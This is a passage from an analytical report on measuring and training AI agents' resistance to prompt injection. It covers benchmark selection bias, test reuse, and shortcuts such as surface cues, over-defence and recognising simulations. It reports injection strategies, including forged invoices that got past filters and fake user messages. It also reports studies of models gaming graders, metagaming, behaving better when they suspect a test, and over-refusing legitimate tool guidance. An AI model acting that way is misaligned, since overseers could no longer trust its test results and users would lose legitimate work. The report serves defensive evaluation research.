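This is a case of the winner's curse, in which the top scorer in a noisy contest tends to be partly lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that top scores on 14 public benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate for the two tied leaders was 0.9 points, slightly more than the median record-setting improvement in 2025, which was 0.8 points. Keeping a benchmark private does not solve the problem, because the inflation comes from chance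 and not from anyone having seen the questions.

According to Xu and colleagues' analysis, the inflation among equally good models shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. In the 20-checkpoint example, bringing it below one percentage point would take about 3,100 scenarios, five times as many as AgentDojo contains.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish between which candidate looked best on a particular set of items and how well the whole procedure of searching and choosing would do on fresh ones. In the example, the figure is 5% for the particular set and 10% for fresh scenarios. Anyone who lets the agent pay bills needs the figure for fresh scenarios.

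The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, which is that it treats the checkpoints' errors as independent. Checkpoints from one training run are close relatives and tend to fail in the same scenarios. If the 129 scenarios happen to be easy for one of them, they are probably easy for the others too, so there is less luck for the selection to exploit. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation *ρ*, the lowest measured rate is on average about

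10% − 4.9 × √(1 − *ρ*) percentage points.

That gives 6.5% for a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% for a correlation of 0.9. If the errors are identical, selection adds no bias, but all 20 checkpoints may still look safer than they are if the test set happens to be easy.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied how correlation between models matters when developers privately test several variants and publish the best. They cite an earlier finding that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model this way before one release. They calculate that 27 variants with correlated errors require the same statistical caution as 5 to 19 independent ones.

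The correlation is hard to estimate because it depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. In one family of closely related models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 across individual questions but only 0.46 between overall scores. The overall score weighted a large benchmark and a much smaller one equally, and the smaller one, on which the models agreed less, contributed about 91% of the random variation. A developer who averages AgentDojo's four suites equally could have a similar problem, since the 105 Slack scenarios would count as much as the 240 workspace ones. The correlation also depends on what would change in a fresh test. When Yang and Chen redrew whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of individual questions, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92.

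Critics of AI companies' release testing make a broader version of the selection argument. If a developer runs the same safety tests on many snapshots of a model, uses the results to steer training, and stops only once enough of the tests pass, the released model is certain to pass most of them. That model may be safe in general, but it may instead have learned the tested cases as special exceptions, or have passed by luck and be as likely as the other snapshots to fail similar tests. It may also recognise tests and behave well in order to be released.

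The 129-scenario example shows roughly how much luck can contribute. Suppose the developer will release any checkpoint against which at most six attacks succeed, or just under 5%. A checkpoint with a true attack success rate of 10% has about a 2.2% chance of passing. If the developer tries 20 such checkpoints with independent errors, there is a 36% chance that at least one passes. A developer who keeps trying will need about 45 checkpoints on average to get a pass. A pass on the first try is therefore much better evidence of a low true rate than a pass on the fortieth, and readers need to know how many checkpoints the developer tried.

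One reply is that much of this testing searches for new failures instead of using a fixed list of cases. If an automated attacker invents new attacks for each checkpoint, the agent has no list to memorise. This helps, but the developer now stops training when that particular attacker stops succeeding, so the training and the test still overlap through the attacker. The critics want developers to run some tests only on the final model. Even these tests begin to influence training if the model fails one and the developer fixes the model and runs the test again.

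The argument justifies giving a pass less weight, but not ignoring it. Luck can make a rate of 10% look like 5%, but it would take an implausibly large number of checkpoints to make 30% look like 5%. Memorised exceptions and test recognition are more worrying because they can produce a gap of any size between the measured and true rates, and a larger set of similar scenarios would not expose them.

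### Reusing a test many times

Choosing once among 20 finished checkpoints is a mild form of test reuse. Developers more often look at the results, change something and test again, so each version depends on earlier scores. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis (the analyst adapts, not the attacker).

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that using a test set to choose a classifier's attributes can inflate its test score even when the data contain nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new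 data. Because the analyst had used the test set to choose the attributes, each one matched the test labels slightly better than chance, and combining 500 of them produced the inflated score.

An agent developer could do the same thing without noticing. Suppose they try hundreds of small changes to the training recipe and keep each one that lowers attack success on the test. Many of those changes will have helped only by chance, and together they could produce an impressive score.

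Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test set. If the training and test scores are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added and counts the query toward a limit. The analyst learns so little about the test set that it stays useful for a very large number of queries, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

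*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions. The organiser publishes a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so entrants cannot build up small gains that come from luck. With *k* submissions and *n* test items, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows in proportion to √*k*, while the Ladder's is at most on the order of (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), which hardly grows with *k*.

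These guarantees are for large test sets. For 20 submissions and 129 scenarios, the Ladder's formula gives an error of nearly 30 percentage points, even before multiplying by the constant it leaves out. An error that large makes it impossible to tell 5% from 10%. But this is a worst-case bound, and actual errors can be far smaller. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting to begin with in the submissions they examined from a competition on the website Kaggle.

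The best-known check on actual practice was also reassuring. By 2019, researchers had spent most of a decade tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

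Accuracy fell, as the theory predicts, but the pattern across models did not fit. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because the most tuning had gone into them. Instead, the ranking barely changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate images.

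Their breakdown of the drop is also useful for injection tests. It separates the effect of fitting the model to the old test from differences in difficulty between the tests and from chance. Suppose attacks succeed in 5% of the old scenarios and 12% of a newly written set. The agent may have overfitted to the old scenarios, or the new attacks may be stronger. One agent's scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. It would help to run several agents on both sets, including some that the developer never tuned on the old set.

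ImageNet remained a reliable test despite heavy reuse partly because the models evaluated on it were similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that any two were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. As with the checkpoints, the scores of similar models differ less by chance, so picking the highest scorer overstates its performance less.

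The ImageNet result is only modestly reassuring for injection tests. The ImageNet set that researchers reused contains 50,000 images, so a typical classifier's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The standard error in the 129-scenario example is almost 14 times as large. Choosing the luckiest of 20 independent classifiers would add less than half a point on ImageNet, compared with five points in the example. The ImageNet researchers also used the test images to tune their classifiers but did not train on them. A developer who trains on injection test scenarios creates a much more direct overlap, which the ImageNet study did not examine.

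### Overlap on the attacker's side

The overlap described so far helps the agent. In this defender-side overlap, the developer used the test material to train or choose the agent, so the measured attack success rate is too low. Attacker-side overlap occurs when the attacker has practised on the test scenarios. An attack refined on the bill-paying scenario will probably work better there than in scenarios it was not made for, so the measured rate is higher than a less prepared attacker would achieve.

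When an attack is trained on the same scenarios used to test it, the overlap makes the test of a defence stricter. Resisting an attacker who has practised on the same scenario is stronger evidence that a defence works than resisting a generic attack. The overlap also makes a new attack look more effective than it is, so a careful experiment on an attack needs held-out scenarios. *Learning to Inject* (2026), for example, trains an attack text on AgentDojo pairs and then adds it unchanged to eight held-out pairs. In the hardest version, the text comes from the banking suite and has to work in Slack, travel and workspace scenarios, with different user tasks and attacker goals.

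An attacker can also adapt to an agent without having seen the test. Peng and colleagues did not update their trained attackers during the test, so each had adapted to its target's weaknesses but not to the particular test items. This is closer to the position of a criminal who practises on a publicly available agent and then sends the resulting attacks to a stranger's inbox.

Selecting the best attack also inflates its measured success rate. If 20 attack templates all have a true success rate of 10%, the best of them will score about 15% on 129 scenarios, assuming independent errors. In some of their tests, Debenedetti and colleagues go further and count a scenario as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds. This models an attacker who uses the best available attack in each case, but it does not measure the success rate of any single attack.

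When both the attacker and the agent have practised on the test scenarios, the attacker's practice tends to raise the attack success rate and the agent's tends to lower it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. A 5% attack success rate could come from a strong agent facing a well-rehearsed attacker or from an agent that has memorised the scenarios.

The same attack can be a test at first and training material later. OpenAI's automated attacker had tried out attacks on the Atlas agent before it produced the resignation email, so replaying the email to that agent would have been a hard test. Once a developer trains the next agent on such an email, replaying it mostly checks whether the training worked.

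## What an agent can learn instead of resistance

If a trained agent ignores the resignation email, the developer knows that it behaved correctly but not which rule it followed. The intended rule is that an agent may use what it reads through its tools as data for the user's task, but not as authority to pursue a new goal. If the user asks it to pay a bill, for example, it should take the payee and the amount from the bill but ignore any instruction there to pay someone else as well.

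An agent that resists prompt injection still has to follow some of the instructions it finds in files and web pages. *RAISED* gives the example of a service that asks for a code it has sent to the user's inbox. An agent changing a password at the user's request has to follow that instruction, because the step serves the user's goal.

Under the reward *U*(1 − *A*), any rule that produces the right actions in every training scenario earns the maximum, even if it would fail elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains an agent in one simulated bank with one attack template. Here is how four rules that the agent might learn would behave:

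| Scenario | Intended rule | "Ignore text with familiar attack wording" | "Never act on guidance from a tool" | "Be suspicious in simulations" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training attack in the training bank | Resists | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| The same theft in new wording | Resists | May obey | Resists | Resists |
| A password change that requires a code from the inbox | Finishes | Finishes | Stops | Finishes |
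| The training attack in a real bank | Resists | Resists | Resists | May obey |

A fixed training set may contain only scenarios like the first row, where all four rules earn the same reward. Adding a few scenarios like the other rows might not help much. If a simple rule fails in a share *q* of the training scenarios, an agent that follows it still earns an average reward of 1 − *q*, or 99% of the maximum when *q* is 1%. An agent that applies the rule consistently will fail all eight runs of each scenario where the rule fails. Those runs all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero, and GRPO can't correct the rule until a run departs from it by chance.

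Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the same problem in models trained on prompts labeled as attacks or harmless. They suggest that a model will rely on a surface feature, such as a word or a position, when that feature carries far more information about the label than the prompt's intent does. But if the labels are correct, intent predicts them perfectly, so no surface feature can do better. A shortcut only has to predict the training labels about as well as intent does and be easier for the model to detect.

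### Wording and position

One way to test whether a model has learned a surface cue is to give it the same instruction from a source with authority and from one without. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, did this with a GPT-3.5 model they had fine-tuned to prioritize the developer's system message over the user's message. The system message told the model when to refuse a request. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to ignore those limits, either in the user's message, where it had no authority, or at the end of the system message, where it did.

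Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% of the time when it came from the system message. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so training had almost eliminated its sensitivity to who gave the instruction. Refusing when the sentence came from the system message is not clearly wrong, since that message contradicted itself, but a model that had learned about authority should not have become less sensitive to the source of an instruction.

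Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so it could not memorise attack wording. The model learned other shortcuts, including which kinds of task usually appear in a system message, so its answers barely changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to one set of hijacking attacks from 33% to 72%.

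The model also gave priority to whatever came first in the prompt. In one test, putting a few general sentences before the main instruction cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the numbers that encode each word's position had a similar effect, which suggests that distance from the start is the cause. Wang and colleagues argue that patching shortcuts one at a time never ends, because training will produce new ones. They instead leave a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user's message, which shows the model more clearly where one ends and the other begins.

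Li and colleagues found that StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train the model itself, can teach it to use a text's position in the prompt as a shortcut for spotting attacks. They put two harmless questions from a general knowledge test in one prompt. Before StruQ training, Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second ones. After training, it refused 6% and 90%. Mistral trained with SecAlign refused 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second ones. In the data used to train these defences, attacks often came late in the prompt.

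The paper's evidence on trigger words is weaker for trained models. It reports that words common in attacks raise refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50 percentage points, but the largest increases came from separate filters. LakeraGuard rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts with trigger words. It still rejected 47.7% after the experimenters removed those words, so the words account for only about 11 points of the 49-point increase. Among the four models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, refusals rose by 0 to 16 points.

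All of these tests used chat models or filters, but *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with tools. It compared AgentDojo's built-in template that poses as an important message from the user with attacks generated for each combination of agent and defence.

For each injection task, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier attacks, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. The list starts with known attacks, including the template. The system places the new attack where the agent will read it and counts the user tasks during which the agent carries out the injection task. It gives the language model these counts, but not the agent's reasoning or which defence the agent uses. After six rounds, the system returns the most successful new attack, which must differ from all the known attacks.

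Ma and colleagues tested five models and ten defences on 389 scenarios from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with attack success counted per scenario.

| Defence | Type | Success of the template attack | Success of generated attacks | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Added prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
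| Spotlighting | Added prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Trained filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Trained filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Trained filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Trained filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits on actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Limits on actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
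| ROPE | Limits on actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

The gap between template and generated attacks is largest for PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI, which all learned from examples what an injection looks like. PIGuard stopped every template attack, but attacks found in two rounds of generation succeeded 26% of the time. The gap is small for the two prompted defences because the template already beat them often. Defences that limit actions depend less on an attack's wording, since they restrict what the agent can do after reading it. Where generated attacks did worse than the template, this was partly because they were not allowed to reuse a known attack, whereas a real attacker would use the template.

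None of the ten defences retrains the agent, so the experiment shows that trained filters rely on surface cues but doesn't show whether trained agents do. The results for models tested without a defence are weak, indirect evidence about trained agents, since some developers train their models against injections. Generated attacks raised the success rate from 0.3% to 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5 (from one scenario to seven) and from 6.9% to 8.7% against GPT-5.4-mini. Neither model seems to have been resisting only the template, though the attacker had only six rounds.

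A defence can also rely on surface cues without training on attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested PromptArmor, which prompts a language model to find and remove injections. In AgentDojo's Slack suite, the standard attack succeeded in 8% of cases. Attacks disguised as trustworthy background information succeeded in another 64%.

The unpaid bill shows how the generated attacks got past PIGuard. In the template version, PIGuard removes an obvious block of commands along with most of the text. The generated version looks like an ordinary invoice with a small extra fee and an "updated" payment account. No sentence reads like a command, so PIGuard passes the whole bill to the agent, which pays the attacker. Across the banking suite, generated attacks succeeded in 56.3% of scenarios with PIGuard and 67.4% without it.

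This attack is also difficult for an agent that follows the intended rule. The user asked it to pay the bill and left the details to the file, so a forged account number is the kind of data the file is allowed to supply. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. With PIGuard in place, generated attacks succeeded in 17.3% of scenarios where the user specified everything, 31.1% where the user left some details open, and 54.2% where the user left the choice of action open. The last figure comes from only 24 scenarios. An agent that has learned to ignore planted commands still needs another source of information, such as a list of known payees, to tell whether an invoice is genuine.

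To test an agent for surface cues, a developer can start with an attack that it reliably resists and make three changes, one at a time:

- Reword the attack but keep its goal and location. The agent should still resist.
- Move the original words into the user's own message. The agent should now carry out the request, because the user has authorised it.
- Put the stock phrases in harmless text, such as an article about fraud that the user wants summarised. The agent should finish the summary.

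An agent that has learned the wording will tend to fail at least one of these. The developer should also try the reworded attack on the untrained agent, to check whether the rewording itself made the attack more or less persuasive.

### Over-defence

Over-defence means treating harmless content as an attack, or abandoning the user's task to be safe. Training can cause it because every attack gives the agent a reason not to follow text from a tool, and there may be few training tasks that give it a reason to.

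*RAISED* documents this in agents trained by imitation and by preference training. In one example, an untrained model changes a password by retrieving a verification code through its tools. The trained model stops at that step and asks the user for the code, even though it was told to finish the job without further help. It still uses tool outputs as information but is less likely to do what they suggest.

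The experimenters trained Google's Gemma with SecAlign++, the method behind Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 39.5% to 1.1%, and utility without an attack fell from 84.5% to 77.3%. On AgentDyn, where outside content often includes instructions that the agent needs, attack success fell from 53.4% to 1.0% and utility from 61.7% to 45.6%. The model lost almost nothing on five other tests of ordinary tool use, and improved by 10 points on one of them. A specific reluctance to follow guidance would explain this pattern better than a general loss of ability. The effect was much smaller in a second model, Nvidia's Nemotron, whose utility rose slightly on AgentDojo and fell by about 3 points on AgentDyn.

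The remedy in *RAISED* is to generate tasks that the agent can finish only by acting on legitimate guidance from a tool. The model then learns to match its original behaviour on the clean version of each task, whether or not the input contains an attack. Gemma trained this way kept a utility of 60.0% on AgentDyn, with an attack success rate of 1.6%.

Reinforcement learning with *U*(1 − *A*) should discourage over-defence, since an agent that stops early earns nothing. But this works only if the training tasks require the agent to act on guidance from tools. By Ma and colleagues' classification, 4 of the 57 user tasks in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites leave the choice of action to outside content. These tasks account for 24 of the 389 attacked scenarios, so an agent that refuses all such guidance could still earn full reward on up to 94% of the scenarios, and on up to about 80%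 in AgentDyn. He and colleagues' agents lost utility despite this reward, and the loss may therefore have other causes as well.

### Faults that reward the wrong behaviour

Over-defence can also come from mistakes in the environment. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo injections overwrite information the user's task requires. One replaces the items and amounts in a bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack cannot pay it.

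Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found checkers that were too strict. In one Slack task, the agent has to send a particular person a summary of an article. The checker requires that person's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends a correct summary in two parts fails. After they fixed both kinds of fault, undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, which means that about 11 percentage points of apparent failure had come from the benchmark.

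The reward determines what an agent would learn from the overwritten bill. Under *U*(1 − *A*), all eight runs normally earn 0 and the agent learns nothing. Under the sum *U* + (1 − *A*), *U* is always 0, so an agent that gives up immediately earns as much as one that searches carefully for the missing amount, and both earn more than one that obeys the attacker. Giving up is the easiest way to get the best available reward, so if overwritten data often accompanies attacks, the agent may learn to abandon any task that contains something suspicious.

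The product reward could also teach the agent to pay an amount from memory, since it may have seen the same bill without an attack earlier in training. If it pays the memorised amount in one of the eight runs, that run earns a reward of 1 and an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. Training would then strongly reinforce paying a sum that does not appear in the document, and an agent with that habit could make serious mistakes with real bills. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not a reported result.

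Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to those the agent has chosen for each step, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped adding these tools to GPT-4o's selection, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. An agent trained on the original version might learn to avoid suspicious-looking tools without learning anything about planted instructions.

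The same benchmark measures utility by checking whether the agent called certain tools, in any order and with any inputs. Some models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, earned perfect utility scores by calling every available tool at every step. Training on this score without attacks would reward that behaviour. InjecAgent, another benchmark, does not measure utility, so an agent trained on it could earn full reward by doing nothing.

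To distinguish over-defence from a broken environment, a developer can replace each injection with harmless text of similar length. If a capable untrained agent still can't finish the task, the injection probably overwrote something important or the checker is wrong, and the scenario needs repair before training.

The developer can then test the agent on pairs of tasks that contain the same instruction. In one task, the user asks for a password change, and a tool's output includes an instruction to retrieve and enter a code. In the other, the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and the same instruction appears in an email. An agent that follows the intended rule enters the code only in the first task, while an over-defensive agent refuses in both. Both agents would pass a test that used only the second task.

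### Recognising the simulation

Injection environments contain signs that they are not real, such as dummy accounts, invented companies and the same few files reused across scenarios. An agent might learn to associate these signs with attacks. Since all of its training takes place in simulations, relying on this association would never reduce its reward.

No published result considered here tests this directly in agents trained on prompt injections. Evidence from other kinds of training and testing shows that models can pick up on a test's design or reason about how someone will grade them, but not that injection training teaches them to do so.

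In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) studied how knowing what tests tend to look like affects a model. They fine-tuned three models on about 106 million tokens of artificial documents describing seven typical features of evaluations, including placeholders, ethical dilemmas and unusual access to information. The documents did not include the test items. For comparison, they fine-tuned two of the models on random web pages. For the third, Nemotron, they used a version from earlier research that was trained on documents describing the model as adding type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment.

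On AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, refusals rose from 9.7% to 30.7% for Nemotron and from 8.0% to 22.7% for Qwen3. They fell from 50.0% to 43.4% for GLM 4.7 Flash, about as much as after training on random web pages. In another test, which gives models opportunities for harmful actions such as blackmail, Nemotron's rate of harmful behaviour fell from 39.7% to 2.8%. GLM's fell from 18.7% to 8.3%, but training on random web pages produced almost the same drop, to 8.0%. The effect is therefore much clearer in Nemotron and Qwen3 than in GLM.

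Among responses in which the model did not mention being tested, refusals were still about 9 points higher on average for Nemotron and Qwen3. A developer who only searches an agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests could miss this kind of effect.

Another possible explanation is that documents about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas make a model more cautious in general. Random web pages are a poor control for this because most do not discuss such things. Nemotron also refused more harmless requests after the training (12.2%, up from 4.5%), which fits general caution. Its refusals rose by 8.5 points on the hypothetical versions of a set of harmful requests and by only 0.5 points on the realistic versions, as test recognition would predict. But Qwen3's refusals rose by 15 points on both.

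A model can also learn to reason about whoever is checking its work. OpenAI, which is studying this with the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls it metagaming. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI reports that metagaming increased while it trained its o3 model to be more capable, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tests. Broader metagaming also increased in tests of engineering ability. In at least one environment, it rose while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

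In one experiment, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment. A second version changed only the incentive, so that a score below the threshold would prevent deployment. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose.

Later safety training did not reliably remove metagaming. In an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs. In a task that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model in the second task learned to behave well for better reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

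Even an agent that does not believe it is in a test might decline to make the attacker's payment because a monitor could notice the transfer. Declining is the right action, but the agent might make the payment when it thinks nobody is watching.

This concern fits prompt injection less well than other misbehaviour. An agent normally gains nothing from sending money to a thief, so it has no obvious reason to behave well only when someone is checking. A more plausible failure is that it watches for planted instructions when its surroundings look like a test and is less careful in an ordinary inbox.

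Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a related pattern from the model's training. An automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that in about 0.1% of episodes, Claude speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. It sometimes chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. It also sometimes speculated that the task might be a trap. Training on injection scenarios, which are traps, could reward that speculation.

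Written reasoning may show only part of the behaviour. Anthropic also used a method that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In about 5% of sampled episodes, it found signs that the model was aware of graders without being prompted and without saying so. Anthropic considers this figure preliminary because it is not yet confident in the method. The most explicit examples in the transcripts came from early in training, and Anthropic found no clear cases of similar written reasoning in the final model. It also found less misbehaviour overall than in earlier models. But none of its tests specifically measured whether the model was gaming its training, and Anthropic agrees that better measurements would be useful.

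A developer could test whether an agent has learned to recognize the simulation by keeping the user task and the attack the same while making the surroundings more realistic. The untrained agent should take the same test, since a realistic inbox may be harder for any agent. If the more realistic version raises attack success from 40% to 42% for the untrained agent and from 2% to 9% for the trained one, the trained agent's extra 5-point increase would be evidence that its resistance depends on signs of a simulation.

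Making the simulation realistic enough is the difficult part. Opus 4.8 very consistently rated real transcripts from inside Anthropic as more realistic than evaluation transcripts, except for a narrow group of tests that ran in working software environments. If the "realistic" inbox still looks artificial to the agent, the gap may stay small even though the agent has learned to recognise simulations.

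Another approach is to change the agent instead of the environment. Anthropic suppressed patterns in Opus 4.8's internal activity that it associates with awareness of being tested. Misbehaviour increased moderately overall, with especially large increases in unprompted deception and cooperation with misuse. Suppressing unrelated patterns usually had a smaller effect in the same direction, and suppressing the test-awareness patterns also made the model's answers worse in general. A developer could repeat this on injection scenarios and check whether attack success rises more than when unrelated patterns are suppressed. They could also measure the agent's utility without an attack to see how much of any change comes from damage to the model, although a badly damaged agent might also be unable to carry out the attacker's task.

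## Does the resistance hold against new attacks and tasks?

A good score after training has two main explanations. The agent may have learned not to take orders from the content it reads, although a determined attacker can still find words that get past this rule. Or it may have learned to resist only the training attacks and others much like them. A developer can also learn which explanation is right by testing the agent on attacks and tasks that weren't in its training.

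A successful attack on a trained agent doesn't show which explanation is right, because under both, enough searching should turn up an attack that works. Unfamiliar kinds of attack that take little effort should succeed much less often than before training if the agent has learned a general rule, but about as often if it has learned only familiar attacks.

### New strategies

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, used language models to build simulated environments, such as hotel booking systems and patient portals, including their tools, user tasks, attacks and checkers. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 60 environments and tested it in 28 others. They first trained the model to imitate successful runs without attacks, then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train it on 329 attacked tasks. The reward was the score on the user task minus the score on the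 injection task.

Every attack used one of six strategies. For one experiment, the researchers trained the model on three of them:

- a fake end to the task, followed by an order to ignore earlier instructions
- a message posing as the user
- a note posing as an unmet requirement in the data

They then tested it on the other three:

- a faked conversation in which the agent has already agreed to pause its work
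- a made-up analysis with a ready-made tool call
- a claim that the user has changed the rules for judging success

For comparison, they trained one version on all six strategies and another on tasks without any attacks.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.19% | 65.57% |
| Tasks without attacks | 28.75% | 71.98% |
| Three strategies | 26.92% | 73.31% |
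| All six strategies | 25.45% | 74.59% |

Each task has several conditions, and both columns show the average share of them that the agent fulfilled, so "attack success" here is not the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

Mou and colleagues point out that training on three strategies works almost as well as training on all six, but so does training without attacks. It accounts for 8.4 of the 10.3 points between the untrained model and the one trained on three strategies. Training on those three strategies removed another 1.8 points, and adding the test strategies removed only 1.5 more. Differences this small could easily be chance, because the test has about 260 attacked runs (87 tasks with three strategies each), which gives each rate a standard error of up to about 3 points. If training on the test strategies themselves barely helps, the experiment can't show much about transfer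 from other strategies.

The 37% baseline for the untrained model is also doubtful. In the paper's main results, attacks on the same model succeed 48% to 54% of the time for each of the three test strategies, and 37% is the average over all six strategies. A higher baseline would make ordinary practice look even more important, but it would not affect the comparison among the trained versions.

Two of the test strategies, the faked conversation and the ready-made tool call, are also only partly new, because both open with wording from the training strategy of posing as the user. Only the claim that the rules have changed is entirely new.

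Training on attacks had a clearer effect on the smaller Qwen3-4B. Training without attacks raised its utility under attack from 38% to 69%, but also raised the attack success rate across all six strategies from 25.1% to 32.4%, probably because a more capable agent is also better at carrying out the attacker's task. Adding attacks to the training lowered the attack success rate to 22.8%.

The benefit also carried over to AgentDojo. Attack success against Qwen3-4B was 14.2% before training, 13.1% after ordinary practice, and 7.2% after training with attacks. These percentages are all consistent with the 949 scenarios in AgentDojo's newer version, so successful attacks fell from 124 after ordinary practice to 68 after training with attacks, which is unlikely to be chance. The drop for Qwen3-8B looks larger, from 27.1% to 18.3%, but the comparison is less certain because the two figures may come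 from different sets of scenarios. Most of the figures for that model match a whole number of attacks out of 144, the size of the banking suite, but 18.3% does not.

AgentDojo's tasks and tools were new to both models, but the attack wording may not have been. The training attacks that pose as the user copy AgentDojo's template. If the AgentDojo test used that template, it measured resistance to a familiar attack in new tasks with new tools.

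### New tasks and surroundings

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions by how far the model should trust them. The system message ranks highest, followed by the application's developer, the user, and tool outputs. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this hierarchy, using tasks far simpler than an agent's usual work.

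In each task, a trusted message sets a rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. A less trusted message tries to make the model break it, and a short Python program checks whether the model followed the rule. Another model, with its safety training removed, writes the less trusted message. It tests drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises them, so the attacks adapt as GPT-5-Mini improves. Some tasks instead contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses.

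The researchers then tested the model on conflicts less like the training tasks. The figures are the share of cases where it followed the more trusted instruction or resisted the injection.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations where the developer and user conflict | 83% | 95% |
| Conversations where the system message and developer conflict | 86% | 86% |
| TensorTrust, a password-guarding game (developer against user) | 76% | 91% |
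| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) concludes that the improvements "generalize to new attacks and new situations". The best evidence for this is the internal prompt-injection test, which includes attacks that try to make an agent send malicious emails, a very different task from including the word "kiwi". The untrained model resisted fewer than half of them. A model that had learned only the wording of its training attacks should not have improved so much.

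The other results are more mixed. Results on CyberSecEval 2 improved by only three points, and results on conflicts between the system message and the developer did not improve. TensorTrust is a weaker test of transfer because guarding a password was one of the training tasks. The internal test uses a fixed set of attacks, so a perfect score means none of those attacks works, but an attacker could still write others.

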